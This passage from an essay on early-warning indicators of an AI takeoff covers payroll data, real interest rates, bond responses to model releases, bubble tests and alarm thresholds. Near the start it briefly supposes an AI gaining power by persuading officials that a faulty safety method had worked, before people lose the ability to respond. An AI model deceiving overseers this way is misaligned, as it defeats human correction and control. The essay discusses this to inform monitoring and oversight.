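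Payroll data are available monthly and cover hundreds of occupations, so they could reveal a spreading effect sooner than productivity figures. Similar declines among older workers would be one sign, and the Stanford data already contain weak evidence of them up to age 34. But the sample leaves out new firms, so it would miss young people who found work at AI start-ups. Job losses also need not mean takeoff, because AI could replace many junior workers while total output grew at its old rate.

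### If output moves too late

Even a perfect measure of output might detect a takeoff too late for people to respond. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argues that people could lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI before economic growth speeds up. He calls this loss the "point of no return". More capable AI would cause both the loss and the faster growth, but each could require different AI abilities and take a different amount of time.

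Speeding up the whole economy would require AI cheap enough to do many people's jobs, then years of building factories and distributing new products. But gaining political power might require only one very capable system advising a faction, even if the system cost a million dollars a day to run. A dangerous system might not need to seize power openly if it could persuade the people in charge that a faulty safety method had worked. Rival governments could also keep their best systems secret, which would limit how much those systems added to measured output.

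Kokotajlo compares this with European colonisation. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, but growth in world output did not pick up much until about 1850. People watching world output would have noticed the change long after it mattered to the conquered peoples.

The comparison is less clear in other data. Britain's population grew by about 0.39 per cent a year from 1500 to 1700, compared with 0.14 per cent over the previous five centuries. World population growth roughly doubled between the same two periods. An observer with figures for the leading countries might therefore have noticed a change before 1700, but these figures are modern reconstructions that nobody had at the time. This history supports watching the countries where AI is most advanced, as well as the world total.

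Kokotajlo accepts that growth might speed up before the point of no return. That is more likely if AI has to transform physical industry before it can become much more powerful, as in the slow view of takeoff. Output data also help to check benchmark results. If AI systems kept setting benchmark records for years while productivity in the industries most exposed to AI stayed on its old trend, the systems would probably be less useful than their scores suggested.

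Governments need these data even if takeoff never happens. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office began assuming that AI would raise productivity. CSIS calculates that federal borrowing could be about $2.2 trillion higher over ten years if recent productivity gains prove temporary.

A signal of takeoff in output data would be much more informative than the absence of one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a takeoff has begun, and that output data would reveal 30 per cent of takeoffs by this stage and give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. A signal would raise the observer's estimate from 20 to 60 per cent, but the absence of one would lower it only to about 16 per cent. The neutral readings of 2026 should therefore reassure people only slightly, unless they are confident that growth would speed up early in a takeoff.

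## What interest rates and share prices can reveal

Financial prices could signal a takeoff before output moves, because they depend on what investors expect. Unlike productivity figures, they are available within seconds and never revised. But an alarm based on prices detects a change in investors' opinions, which can be wrong.

Real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) have a clearer theoretical link to growth than share prices do. They are one of the series in Stanford's tracker, which in July 2026 graded them as mild evidence of takeoff.

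### From expected growth to interest rates

People who expect to be much richer next year have less reason to save this year. Suppose that doubling someone's consumption halves the value they place on an extra dollar. If their consumption will grow at rate *g*, a dollar next year is worth only 1/(1 + *g*) as much to them as a dollar today. Impatience, *ρ*, multiplies that value by a further 1/(1 + *ρ*). They will lend only if the real interest rate *r* makes up for both, so 1 + *r* must be at least (1 + *ρ*)(1 + *g*). For small rates, *r* is about *ρ* + *g*.

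Economists call the general version the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*.

Here *σ* is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. The table shows what happens if expected growth rises from 2 to 10 per cent and *ρ* is 1 per cent.

| *σ* | Real rate at 2% growth | Real rate at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 21% |
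| 1 | 3% | 11% |
| 2 | 2% | 6% |

An expected catastrophe also raises real interest rates, because people have no reason to save for a future in which they will be dead (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*). A 1 per cent annual chance of human extinction would add about one percentage point to the real rate. High real rates could therefore mean that investors expect either explosive growth or extinction, but could not show which.

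Uncertainty counteracts both effects, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. If growth varies randomly from year to year, the rule subtracts the variance of growth divided by 2*σ*². With *σ* at 0.5, raising the standard deviation of annual growth from 2 to 10 points would lower the real rate by about 1.9 points.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real rates with inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts by one percentage point, ten-year real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, averaging 0.53 across versions of the test. At that average, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 10 per cent would add about 4 points to real rates.

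This is good evidence for the direction of the effect but weak evidence for its size in a takeoff. Changes in expected growth explained at most 10 per cent of the variation in changes in real rates. Chow and colleagues also dropped cases where expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, so a jump of 8 points lies far outside their data. They also found that high real rates tended to come before decades of faster growth, but their longest record for this, Britain's, contains fewer than four separate decades.

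### What a real yield of 2.9 per cent can rule out

The ten-year real yield on US government bonds was 2.91 per cent on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). If *ρ* is 1 per cent and *σ* is 1, that yield corresponds to expected growth of 1.9 per cent a year, which is ordinary. Expected growth would be about 4 per cent if *σ* were 0.5, and about 1 per cent if *σ* were 2. Real yields were over 4 per cent in early 2000, and no takeoff followed.

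The 30-year real yield was 2.75 per cent when Halperin discussed it in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). That was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but far below what he would expect if investors were confident that growth would soon reach 30 per cent. He thought that an expected rise in growth to 5 per cent would be hard to detect from interest rates.

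Investors could also give takeoff a substantial probability without moving yields much, because a bond's price averages over possible futures. Suppose *σ* is 1 and growth may jump from 2 to 10 per cent in five years. If investors were certain of the jump, a ten-year bond would be worth 33 per cent less (1 − *e*<sup>−0.4</sup>). If they gave it a 29 per cent probability (0.095/0.33), the bond's price would fall by only 9.5 per cent, which is equivalent to a one-point rise in its yield. The next table gives the same calculation for other outcomes and for a 30-year bond.

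| Possible outcome | Probability that adds 1 point to the 10-year yield | Probability that adds 1 point to the 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5% growth from year 5 | 68% | 49% |
| 10% growth from year 5 | 29% | 30% |
| 30% growth from year 5 | 13% | 26% |
| Extinction before the bond matures | 10% | 26% |

An effect of one percentage point is easy to miss, because nobody knows what real yields would be without AI. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) compared four models of the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would prevail after temporary disturbances had passed. The models' estimates typically differed by about a point. Yields can also move this much within a year. The 30-year Treasury yield, not adjusted for inflation, rose from 4.63 per cent in February 2026 to 5.66 per cent in October, according to Morningstar's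 *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026).

The yield of 2.91 per cent is therefore strong evidence that investors were not confident of explosive growth by the early 2030s. But they could have given 30 per cent growth a one-in-eight chance without a detectable effect on the yield.

### Whether investors have the right model

When Chow and colleagues first made this argument in January 2023, they said real rates were low either because transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or because financial markets were badly underestimating it.

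One reason to trust the market is that a trader who knew better could make a lot of money. If the yield on a 30-year bond that pays everything at maturity rose from 3 to 4 per cent, its price would fall by 26 per cent, and anyone who had bet against it would profit. But the bet pays off only if other investors change their minds while the trader can still enjoy the money. A trader who expected extinction, or such abundance that money hardly mattered, would have less reason to bet.

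Investors also seem to disagree. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer high expected growth, with great uncertainty, from the largest US technology companies' spending on AI. Bond yields give no comparable sign of fast growth. The companies, bond investors or both may be wrong, or the companies may expect large profits from AI without expecting it to affect the whole economy much.

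Another possibility is that investors expect rapid growth but would not respond to it as the Ramsey rule predicts. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not a single thing. Chow and colleagues accept a version of this, because new products could keep extra money valuable even to rich people. For example, someone who expects a costly treatment for ageing in 2035 has good reason to save for it.

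### How bonds move when a new AI model comes out

If news about AI affects expected growth, bond yields should respond when companies release stronger models. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* Their updated results cover 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a model. For each date, they tracked US government bond yields from 30 trading days before the release to 30 days after.

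Yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks. It tended to start 10 to 15 trading days before a model's release, possibly because outside experts had early access to some models. Inflation-linked yields fell too, so lower expected inflation cannot be the whole explanation.

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could produce such a fall by drawing 5,000 sets of random dates from the same calendar years. The probability of a result this extreme was 3.9 per cent in the window of 15 days either side of a release, after adjusting for the number of maturities tested. In the 30-day window it was 13 per cent, which is not statistically significant.

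They also split the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved the expected date of general AI closer or further away. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that brought the date closer and showed no significant change around the other 13. This makes it more likely that investors were responding to AI rather than to other news that came out at the same time.

The average fall in bond yields around a release is too small to use as an alarm after just one. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, reports that the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points on one day in October 2026, nearly as much as the average fall over a whole release window.

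Christensen and Rudebusch used a different method and also found a fall. They added up changes in the natural rate of interest over three-day windows around 26 AI releases and got a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, although the natural rate rose by about one percentage point between 2020 and 2025. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of that rise and monetary policy meetings for none of it, so Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

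This is evidence against AI releases as the cause of higher rates, but weaker evidence against AI in general. Investors could have changed their minds gradually as they saw companies use the technology, and that would not show up in a few three-day windows. But much of the rise in rates came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when few investors were paying attention to AI.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

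Under the Ramsey rule, falling yields mean that investors expected slower growth or thought an extreme outcome less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that each release would have had to lower expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the reduction in expected growth would add up to 1.47 percentage points, which is most of ordinary growth. That is hard to believe, so they consider other explanations.

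AI could lower interest rates even while it speeds up growth, because the people who buy safe bonds may not share in the gains. If they expect to lose their jobs while shareholders get richer, they will save more. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the risk-free interest rate falls almost to zero. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite result. In that model, each household's share of AI labour depended on its wealth when the technology arrived, and interest rates rose substantially beforehand. Whether interest rates rise or fall therefore depends on who investors think will own AI.

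A related explanation is that AI's gains go mainly to wealthy people, who save a large part of them. Their savings push interest rates down, even if everyone expects to be better off.

A third explanation is that good news about AI lowers Treasury yields by making the US government more likely to repay its debt. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes US debt safer because tax revenue rises much more than spending does. Official budget estimates imply that if productivity growth fell by 0.1 points a year for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. But the price of insurance against a US government default changed little around AI releases, which counts against this explanation.

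None of these explanations shows why yields did not rise when a release disappointed forecasters. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the disappointing releases were still mildly good news. Those releases raised the forecast probability of human-level AI by 2040 by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for the others.

Yields are hard to use for detecting takeoff because good news about AI could either raise or lower them. An alarm that responds only to rising real rates could miss a growing belief in takeoff, while one that responds to moves in either direction would give more false alarms.

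### Other forces on yields in 2026

Real borrowing costs in major economies had reached their highest level in more than a decade by August 2026. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links the rise to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments. AI could therefore raise interest rates simply because companies are borrowing to build data centres, even if the data centres never speed up growth.

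Analysts disagreed about how much of the recent rise in long-term yields came from AI. According to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the rise to AI, mostly through expectations of faster growth, and considered inflation and government deficits more important. Klein (2026), in *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, saw the rise as a sign of growing confidence in the economy, while Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, blamed the US budget deficit.

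Two sell-offs that autumn gave conflicting evidence. In October, Yardeni linked a fall in yields to an AI scare, even though high inflation figures would normally have pushed yields up. In early November, AI shares fell because investors worried about tighter rules for data centres, and long-term yields hardly moved. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), Brooks takes this as support for the deficit explanation. A single week is weak evidence either way, since other news could have hidden an effect of a few hundredths of a percentage point.

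### Why share prices are harder to read

The share prices of AI companies and chipmakers are harder to interpret than interest rates because, as Chow and colleagues explain, a takeoff could raise or lower them. Extinction would make shares worthless. Governments might take over a company that developed transformative AI, or tax away its profits. The gains might also go to companies whose shares the public cannot buy, such as OpenAI at the time of the paper.

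Faster growth also has two opposing effects on the price of a share. If dividends grow at a constant rate, a share is worth

dividend / (discount rate − dividend growth).

Higher growth raises future dividends, but under the Ramsey rule it also raises the rate at which investors discount them. If *σ* is 1, the two effects cancel. If *σ* is below 1, the discount rate rises by more than growth does and share prices fall. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response to AI releases in the S&P 500 or in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia. This is consistent with the two effects cancelling, but shares are so volatile that it is also consistent with no effect at all.

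### Testing for explosive prices

Another approach is to ask whether prices are rising in an explosive way, without first deciding what they ought to be. The standard method comes from Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles*. An analyst takes a series *y*, usually the ratio of share prices to dividends, and regresses its latest change on its previous level:

change in *y* = *α* + *β* × previous *y* + effects of recent changes + noise.

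If *β* is negative, the ratio tends to return to an average. If *β* is zero, it wanders at random. If *β* is positive, the ratio rises faster as it gets higher. With *β* at 0.02 a month and *α* at −0.4, for example, the ratio would stay still at 20, rise by 0.2 a month at 30 and rise by 0.4 a month at 40. The bubble test is called "right-tailed" because it checks whether *β* is positive, while economists usually run this regression to check whether it is negative.

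To date the start of an explosive period, the analyst repeats the regression every month:

1. Take all windows of data that end in the current month, from the shortest allowed up to the whole history. With 400 months of data, the usual minimum is about 40 months.
2. Calculate the *t*-statistic for *β* in each window (the estimate divided by its standard error) and keep the largest.
3. Compare it with the value that simulated random walks exceed only 5 per cent of the time.

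The explosive period starts in the first month the statistic passes this threshold and ends when the statistic drops back below it. Very short episodes do not count. Trying many starting points matters because an old boom and crash inside a single long window can hide a new boom.

The test uses only past data, so an analyst can run it in real time. But the 5 per cent error rate applies to each month separately, so false alarms build up as they do with repeated break tests.

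Phillips and colleagues applied the method to the S&P 500 from 1871 to 2010. It detected explosive prices about a year before the crashes of 1929 and 1987. It detected them again in 1995, more than four years before the dot-com peak of March 2000. It also gave a signal during the collapse of 2008, because a rapid fall can look explosive too. It gave another in the mid-1950s, but no great crash followed, and the index never fell back to its level of early 1955.

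### A bubble, a takeoff or both

A bubble makes prices explosive because buyers pay more than they think the dividends are worth, hoping to sell at an even higher price. If investors require a return of 7 per cent a year, this excess has to grow by 7 per cent a year on average. Dividends usually grow more slowly, so the excess makes up more and more of the price.

Sensible investors can produce the same pattern if they gradually come to expect faster growth. The next table uses the share-price formula with a constant discount rate of 7 per cent.

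| Expected dividend growth | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share price divided by dividend | 20 | 25 | 33 | 50 |

Expected growth rises by one point at each step, but the price-dividend ratio rises by 5, then 8, then 17. The test could therefore classify prices as explosive even if every price is a fair estimate of future dividends. Dividing prices by dividends removes only growth that has already happened, so the growth investors expect still affects the ratio.

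A positive result for AI shares would therefore not show whether investors had recognised a takeoff or were inflating a bubble. The end of an explosive period would be equally ambiguous, because stricter rules for data centres, like those investors feared in November 2026, could lower share prices even if AI research kept accelerating.

Other data can help separate the two explanations. If profits keep catching up with earlier forecasts, a bubble becomes less likely. If only AI shares rise while real interest rates and growth forecasts stay the same, investors probably expect high profits for a few companies rather than a takeoff. Many indicators of financial crises track rising debt, which helps show how much damage a crash would do but not whether growth has changed.

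The two explanations can also both be true. The 1995 signal came shortly before a real rise in US productivity growth in the late 1990s, yet the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002.

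## Setting the alarm: weighing false alarms against delay

Every alarm needs a threshold, and setting it means deciding how many false alarms to accept for a quicker warning. Lorden's bound gives the delay that goes with a chosen average run length, but it doesn't determine which run length to choose. Economists have worked on the same choice for financial crises since the 1990s. They have a large advantage over anyone watching for takeoff, because they can test their alarms on dozens of past crises.

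### The signals approach

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed watching many indicators separately. Each gives a warning when it passes its own threshold, and a warning counts as correct if a crisis follows within 24 months. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, explains the steps:

1. Define a crisis. An index combines falls in a country's currency with losses of its foreign reserves. A crisis is a month in which the index is more than 2.5 standard deviations above its average.
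2. Choose an indicator, such as the change in exports over the past year.
3. Set the threshold as a percentile of the indicator's own history in each country. If the threshold is the lowest 10 per cent, exports have to fall by 4.5 per cent to trigger a warning in Thailand and by 6.5 per cent in Mexico.
4. Sort every month into one of the four cells below.
5. Repeat with other percentiles and keep the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio.

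| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A | B |
| No warning | C | D |

The noise-to-signal ratio is the share of calm months with a false alarm, divided by the share of pre-crisis months with a correct warning:

[B / (B + D)] / [A / (A + C)].

Suppose an indicator gives warnings in 20 of 50 pre-crisis months (40 per cent) and 20 of 200 calm months (10 per cent). Dividing the calm share by the pre-crisis share gives a ratio of 0.25. An indicator that gave warnings at random would have a ratio of 1.

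The ratio also determines how much a warning should change an observer's mind, because dividing the odds of a crisis by the ratio gives the odds after a warning. In the example, the odds start at 50 to 200, or 0.25, and a warning raises them to 1, which is a 50 per cent chance. Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), in *Early Warning System*, report these results for 87 currency crises and 29 banking crises:

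| Indicator and type of crisis | Noise-to-signal ratio | Crises with a warning | Chance of crisis in any month | Chance after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate, currency | 0.22 | 58% | 27% | 62% |
| Share prices, currency | 0.46 | 66% | 29% | 48% |
| Real interest rate, currency | 0.77 | 89% | 27% | 32% |
| Real exchange rate, banking | 0.35 | 52% | 10% | 24% |

The real exchange rate was the best indicator for both types of crisis, but its warnings of banking crises were much weaker, mostly because banking crises were rarer. Even with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.22, a warning would have raised the chance of a banking crisis only from 10 to 33 per cent. The same problem should be worse for takeoff, because it has never happened.

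An indicator with a low ratio can still miss many crises. Edison found that the real exchange rate had the best ratio but ranked only 15th for the share of crises it signalled at least once. It gave warnings for long periods before some crises and none before others.

The method did less well on new data. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, tested how well three models published before 1997 would have predicted the Asian crisis if used in late 1996. Two gave no useful forecasts, and the third was somewhat informative but unreliable. When Edison tried to reproduce the original results for the same 20 countries, only seven of the 14 indicators gave a warning before at least half of the crises, down from 13. Revised data may explain part of the difference.

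### Weighing the two errors

The noise-to-signal ratio ignores how much each kind of error costs. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, added the missing weights with a loss function:

loss = *q* × share of pre-crisis periods missed + (1 − *q*) × share of calm periods with false alarms.

A policymaker who fears missed crises more than false alarms has a *q* above 0.5. Never raising an alarm means missing every crisis, for a loss of *q*, while always raising one gives a loss of 1 − *q*. An indicator is useful only if its loss is smaller than both.

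Alessi and Detken applied this to booms in share and property prices in 18 rich countries, with data from 1970 to 2007. They wanted a warning up to six quarters before a costly boom. They called a boom costly if total growth over the next three years fell at least three percentage points short of potential. The next table shows the best of their 89 indicators for different values of *q*.

| *q* | Best indicator | Correct warnings | False alarms | Loss avoided |
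|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Global money supply | 38% | 6% | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | Global credit gap | 82% | 32% | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | Global credit gap | 82% | 32% | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | Global credit gap | 88% | 41% | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | Output | 99% | 63% | 0.07 |

The credit gap is the ratio of private credit to GDP, minus its slow-moving trend. At *q* = 0.5, it gave a warning in 82 per cent of the quarters before costly booms and a false alarm in 32 per cent of the others. For 95 per cent of the booms, it gave at least one warning before the boom or in its first three quarters. But even the best indicators were hardly more useful than having no indicator for someone who cared mainly about missed booms or mainly about false alarms.

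These results make the indicators look somewhat better than they should, because Alessi and Detken used revised data and chose the percentile for each threshold after seeing which booms had been costly. The journal version has a more modest title, *Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles* (2011). In one important test outside the evaluation period, the boom of 2005 to 2007, the credit gap gave persistent warnings but the money-supply indicator gave none.

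How well the credit-to-GDP gap works depends on how economists measure it. According to the Bank for International Settlements, quoted by CFO, a gap for Britain based only on bank lending showed no large build-up before 2008, while one based on all credit clearly did. Using nearly 150 years of data from 15 countries, Kauko and Tölö (2019) concluded in *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap* that the trend should adapt much faster than in the standard version. Giese, Andersen and colleagues found that the gap had worked well before past British banking crises but warned that this did not guarantee future success.

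### What one alarm about AI would mean

The acceleration detector tested on artificial benchmark data had a false-alarm rate of 38 per cent. Assuming a hit rate of 90 per cent, one alarm raises a 10 per cent prior (odds of 1 to 9) to only 21 per cent. The detector's noise-to-signal ratio is 0.38/0.90, or 0.42, so each independent alarm multiplies the odds by about 2.4, and a second would raise the probability to 38 per cent.

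The loss function shows when such a weak alarm is worth acting on. It uses shares of each kind of period, so *q* has to reflect how rare real accelerations are as well as how much each error costs:

*q* / (1 − *q*) = odds of an acceleration × (cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm).

With odds of 1 to 9, *q* = 0.5 therefore means that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The detector is useful if a miss is between about 4 and 56 times as bad. Below that range, the 21 per cent probability of a regime change after an alarm is too low to justify a response. Above it, the observer should respond even without an alarm, because the probability is still about 2 per cent.

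The figure of 38 per cent after two alarms depends heavily on the alarms being independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. Alarms that share benchmarks aren't independent. If a new benchmark is easier than analysts thought, every index that includes it will rise too fast. Alarms that cover the same companies have a similar problem, because one unusually large model can put a kink in the public index, the developer's own index and METR's time horizons at once.

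Suppose a false alarm from the first detector raises the second's false-alarm rate from 38 to 80 per cent, and a correct alarm from the first raises the second's hit rate to 95 per cent. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of a regime change by only 0.95/0.80, or 1.19. After both alarms, the probability of a regime change is 24 per cent, barely more than after the first alone. A second detector based on payroll records, or on the computing power needed to reach a fixed score, would be better than one based on another average of the same benchmarks.

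If the alarms are independent, requiring both to fire cuts the false-alarm rate from 38 to 14 per cent and the hit rate from 90 to 81 per cent. Responding to either one catches 99 per cent of accelerations but raises the false-alarm rate to 62 per cent. At *q* = 0.5, requiring both is clearly better, unless waiting for the slower alarm takes too long.

### Where the starting probability could come from

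Surveys of forecasters are one source of priors. In METR's August 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029.

The study measured progress in effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. A model trained with twice the computing power and methods twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. For progress to count as three times as fast, effective compute would have to multiply as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. The experts' median probability of this happening was 20 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent.

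| Starting probability | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (superforecasters) | 17% | 33% |
| 10% | 21% | 38% |
| 20% (experts) | 37% | 58% |

The choice of prior matters about as much as a second alarm. These priors are weak evidence because they come from small, unrepresentative groups whose members disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. They also cover the whole period to 2029, so the probability that a tripling had already begun on a given date should be lower.

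The two-year period has to end before 2029, so the last one that could count begins at the end of 2026. Progress on the public capability index has roughly doubled in speed since early 2024. If index points are a fair stand-in for effective compute, the pace would have to rise by about another 50% and stay there for two years to qualify. METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its speed by October 2026 covers only one company, but its baseline was already faster than the survey's.

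These developments make a tripling more likely than it seemed in August 2025, so an observer could reasonably start from a higher prior than the survey's figures. But an observer who raises the prior because of METR's finding cannot also count it as a new alarm.

### The price of delay

An acceleration missed at one reading can usually be detected at a later one, so the harm from a miss comes mostly from delay. If progress runs at *r* times its old pace, a lag of *L* months means that *r* × *L* months' worth of progress at the old pace happens before detection. At five times the old pace, a three-month lag means 15 months' worth.

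The figure measures how far AI capabilities advance while safety tests, security and laws stay where they were. That progress isn't a loss in itself. In Anthropic's case, recognition took about 13 months. If the pace doubled at the start of that period, then by the time the public had METR's estimate, the company had made as much progress as it would have made in about 26 months at the old pace.

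Each month of delay does more harm when an acceleration is faster, but faster accelerations are also easier to detect. The next table applies the earlier rule for a change of slope to the example of a monthly capability measure that used to double every seven months. The last column adds the harm from four more months of delay for investigation and publication, roughly the time METR needed in 2026.

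| New pace | Months to detect | Old-pace months of progress before detection | Further old-pace months during a four-month investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| 2 times | 7 | 15 | 8 |
| 3 times | 5 | 14 | 12 |
| 5 times | 3 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 times | 2 | 17 | 40 |

The loss from waiting for enough data hardly depends on the size of the acceleration, but the loss from a fixed delay afterwards rises in proportion to it. When the acceleration is mild, the best way to save time is to collect better data. When it is fivefold, it is more valuable to shorten the investigation, for example by agreeing on access to company records in advance.

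The rule may be too optimistic about the largest accelerations, as the simulations on artificial benchmark data suggested.

### The price of a false alarm

The most direct harm from a false alarm is the benefit people give up by responding to it. If a company delays research for three months because of a false alarm, it loses three months of progress at the old pace, along with any medicines or other products that would have followed. It may also lose ground to competitors that ignored the alarm.

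As a rough comparison, suppose each month of progress that society is unprepared for does as much net harm as a month of ordinary progress does good, and that a three-month pause would prevent all of the harm. At five times the old pace, failing to pause would do as much harm as 15 months of ordinary progress does good, while pausing needlessly would lose the good of three months. The ratio of these losses is 5, so a single alarm from the detector would justify the pause, since one alarm requires a ratio of about 4. At twice the old pace the ratio is only 2, so it would take two independent alarms, which together require a ratio of 1.6.

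False alarms can also damage the reputation of whoever raises them. Alessi and Detken think central bankers usually have a *q* below 0.5 for this reason. If a central bank cools a boom because of a false alarm, the public will blame it for the slowdown. If the alarm was correct and the policy worked, people may still say that interest rates were too high, because they never saw the crash that the policy prevented. Missing a boom seems less harmful, because the bank can cut interest rates and lend freely once prices fall.

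That last argument applies poorly to AI. A central bank has well-tested tools for limiting the damage after a crash, but a government that learned too late of a fast takeoff might have few options left. Officials could still share the central bankers' caution, because they would be blamed personally for a false alarm, while the harm from a missed one would be spread across everyone.

After a false alarm, people may also pay less attention to the next one. Grace (2021) collected social media posts by people ignoring fire alarms at airports, hospitals and homes. One resident expected to sit through a real fire someday because the building's alarm went off so often. The posts are weak evidence that false alarms reduce attention, because Grace searched for people who ignored alarms. They cannot show how common this is, or whether people who had heard fewer false alarms would have responded better.

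The effect could be large even if each false alarm did only modest damage. If each one made a fifth of the remaining audience stop responding, only about half would still respond after three. The average listener would then respond to only 46 per cent of accelerations, even if the detector caught 90 per cent of them. An alarm on the public index that fires falsely every three years would produce three false alarms in nine years.

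Analysts can protect their credibility by publishing a probability with each alarm. An analyst who announces a 21 per cent chance of a real acceleration expects about four in five such alarms to be false. A single false alarm therefore does not show that the forecast was wrong, and readers can judge the analyst's record over many alarms.

### Responding in steps

So far, the calculations have assumed a choice between doing nothing and one fixed response. With several possible responses, each can have its own threshold. If a step wastes *C* when nothing has changed and brings a net benefit of *B* when the acceleration is real, it is worth taking once the probability exceeds

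*C* / (*B* + *C*).

The costs and benefits in the next table are invented, but they show how much the thresholds can differ.

| Step | Cost if nothing has changed | Net benefit if the acceleration is real | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the tests and request companies' computing records | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Tighten security and give outside evaluators more access | 5 | 25 | 17% |
| Delay the next large training run by three months | 30 | 30 | 50% |
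| Halt frontier training for several years | 200 | 100 | 67% |

An observer with a 10 per cent prior would take the first step before any alarm. One alarm would justify the second step, but the third would require three independent alarms, which give a probability of 60 per cent. A false-alarm rate of 38 per cent is acceptable for an alarm that leads to a request for records, but it would be far too high for one that halted AI development.

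Checking company records first also makes it less likely that officials will take a drastic step, such as delaying a training run, because of a false alarm. If the records show that a company doubled its computing power for experiments in the month of the apparent break, AI is less likely to have caused the break, and no one has to delay a training run. Reversible steps also do less harm, because officials can end them when new data no longer support the alarm. Officials could give each measure an expiry date so that keeping it would require fresh evidence.

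Graded responses also change how sensitive the first alarm should be. Suppose a change has a probability *ρ* of starting in each quarter, a false alarm costs *F*, and each quarter of delay after a real change costs *D*. False alarms then cost *F*/*g* per quarter on average, where *g* is the average run length. The expected cost of delay is about *ρD* ln(*g*)/*I* per quarter, where *I* is the average evidence in each reading after the change. The sum is smallest when

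*g* = *FI* / (*ρD*).

For a 3-point rise in productivity growth, *I* is about 0.5. If *ρ* is 1 per cent and a false alarm does as much damage as 16 quarters of delay, the best average run length is 800 quarters, or 200 years, and detection takes about 10 quarters. If a less damaging first response cuts the damage from a false alarm to a tenth, the best average run length is 20 years and detection takes about six quarters. The observer then gets a warning about a year earlier, but also ten times as many false alarms.

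Financial regulators already use a version of this. Under the Basel III banking rules, they use the credit gap to help decide how much extra capital banks should hold during a credit boom, and they can later release that capital. They combine the gap with judgement, so a false alarm need not cause a drastic response. Edison similarly concluded that an early-warning system works best as a diagnostic tool for finding countries that need a closer look.

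AI companies' thresholds could form a similar ladder. A twofold speed-up could trigger outside checks and better security, while the fivefold rules could trigger the more burdensome measures. If companies waited for a fivefold speed-up before acting, they would make no use of the earlier warning from a twofold one.

### Would anyone agree that the alarm had sounded?

A well-chosen threshold is of little use if people dispute every alarm. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that no sign short of artificial general intelligence itself would create agreement that it was time to act.

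Yudkowsky's argument starts from a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. If students in groups of three had acted independently at that rate, someone would have reported it in 98 per cent of groups, but someone did in only three of the eight groups. Yudkowsky thinks people fear looking foolish, so they stay calm and mistake one another's calm for evidence of safety. Smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but the alarm gets people to leave because it makes leaving socially acceptable.

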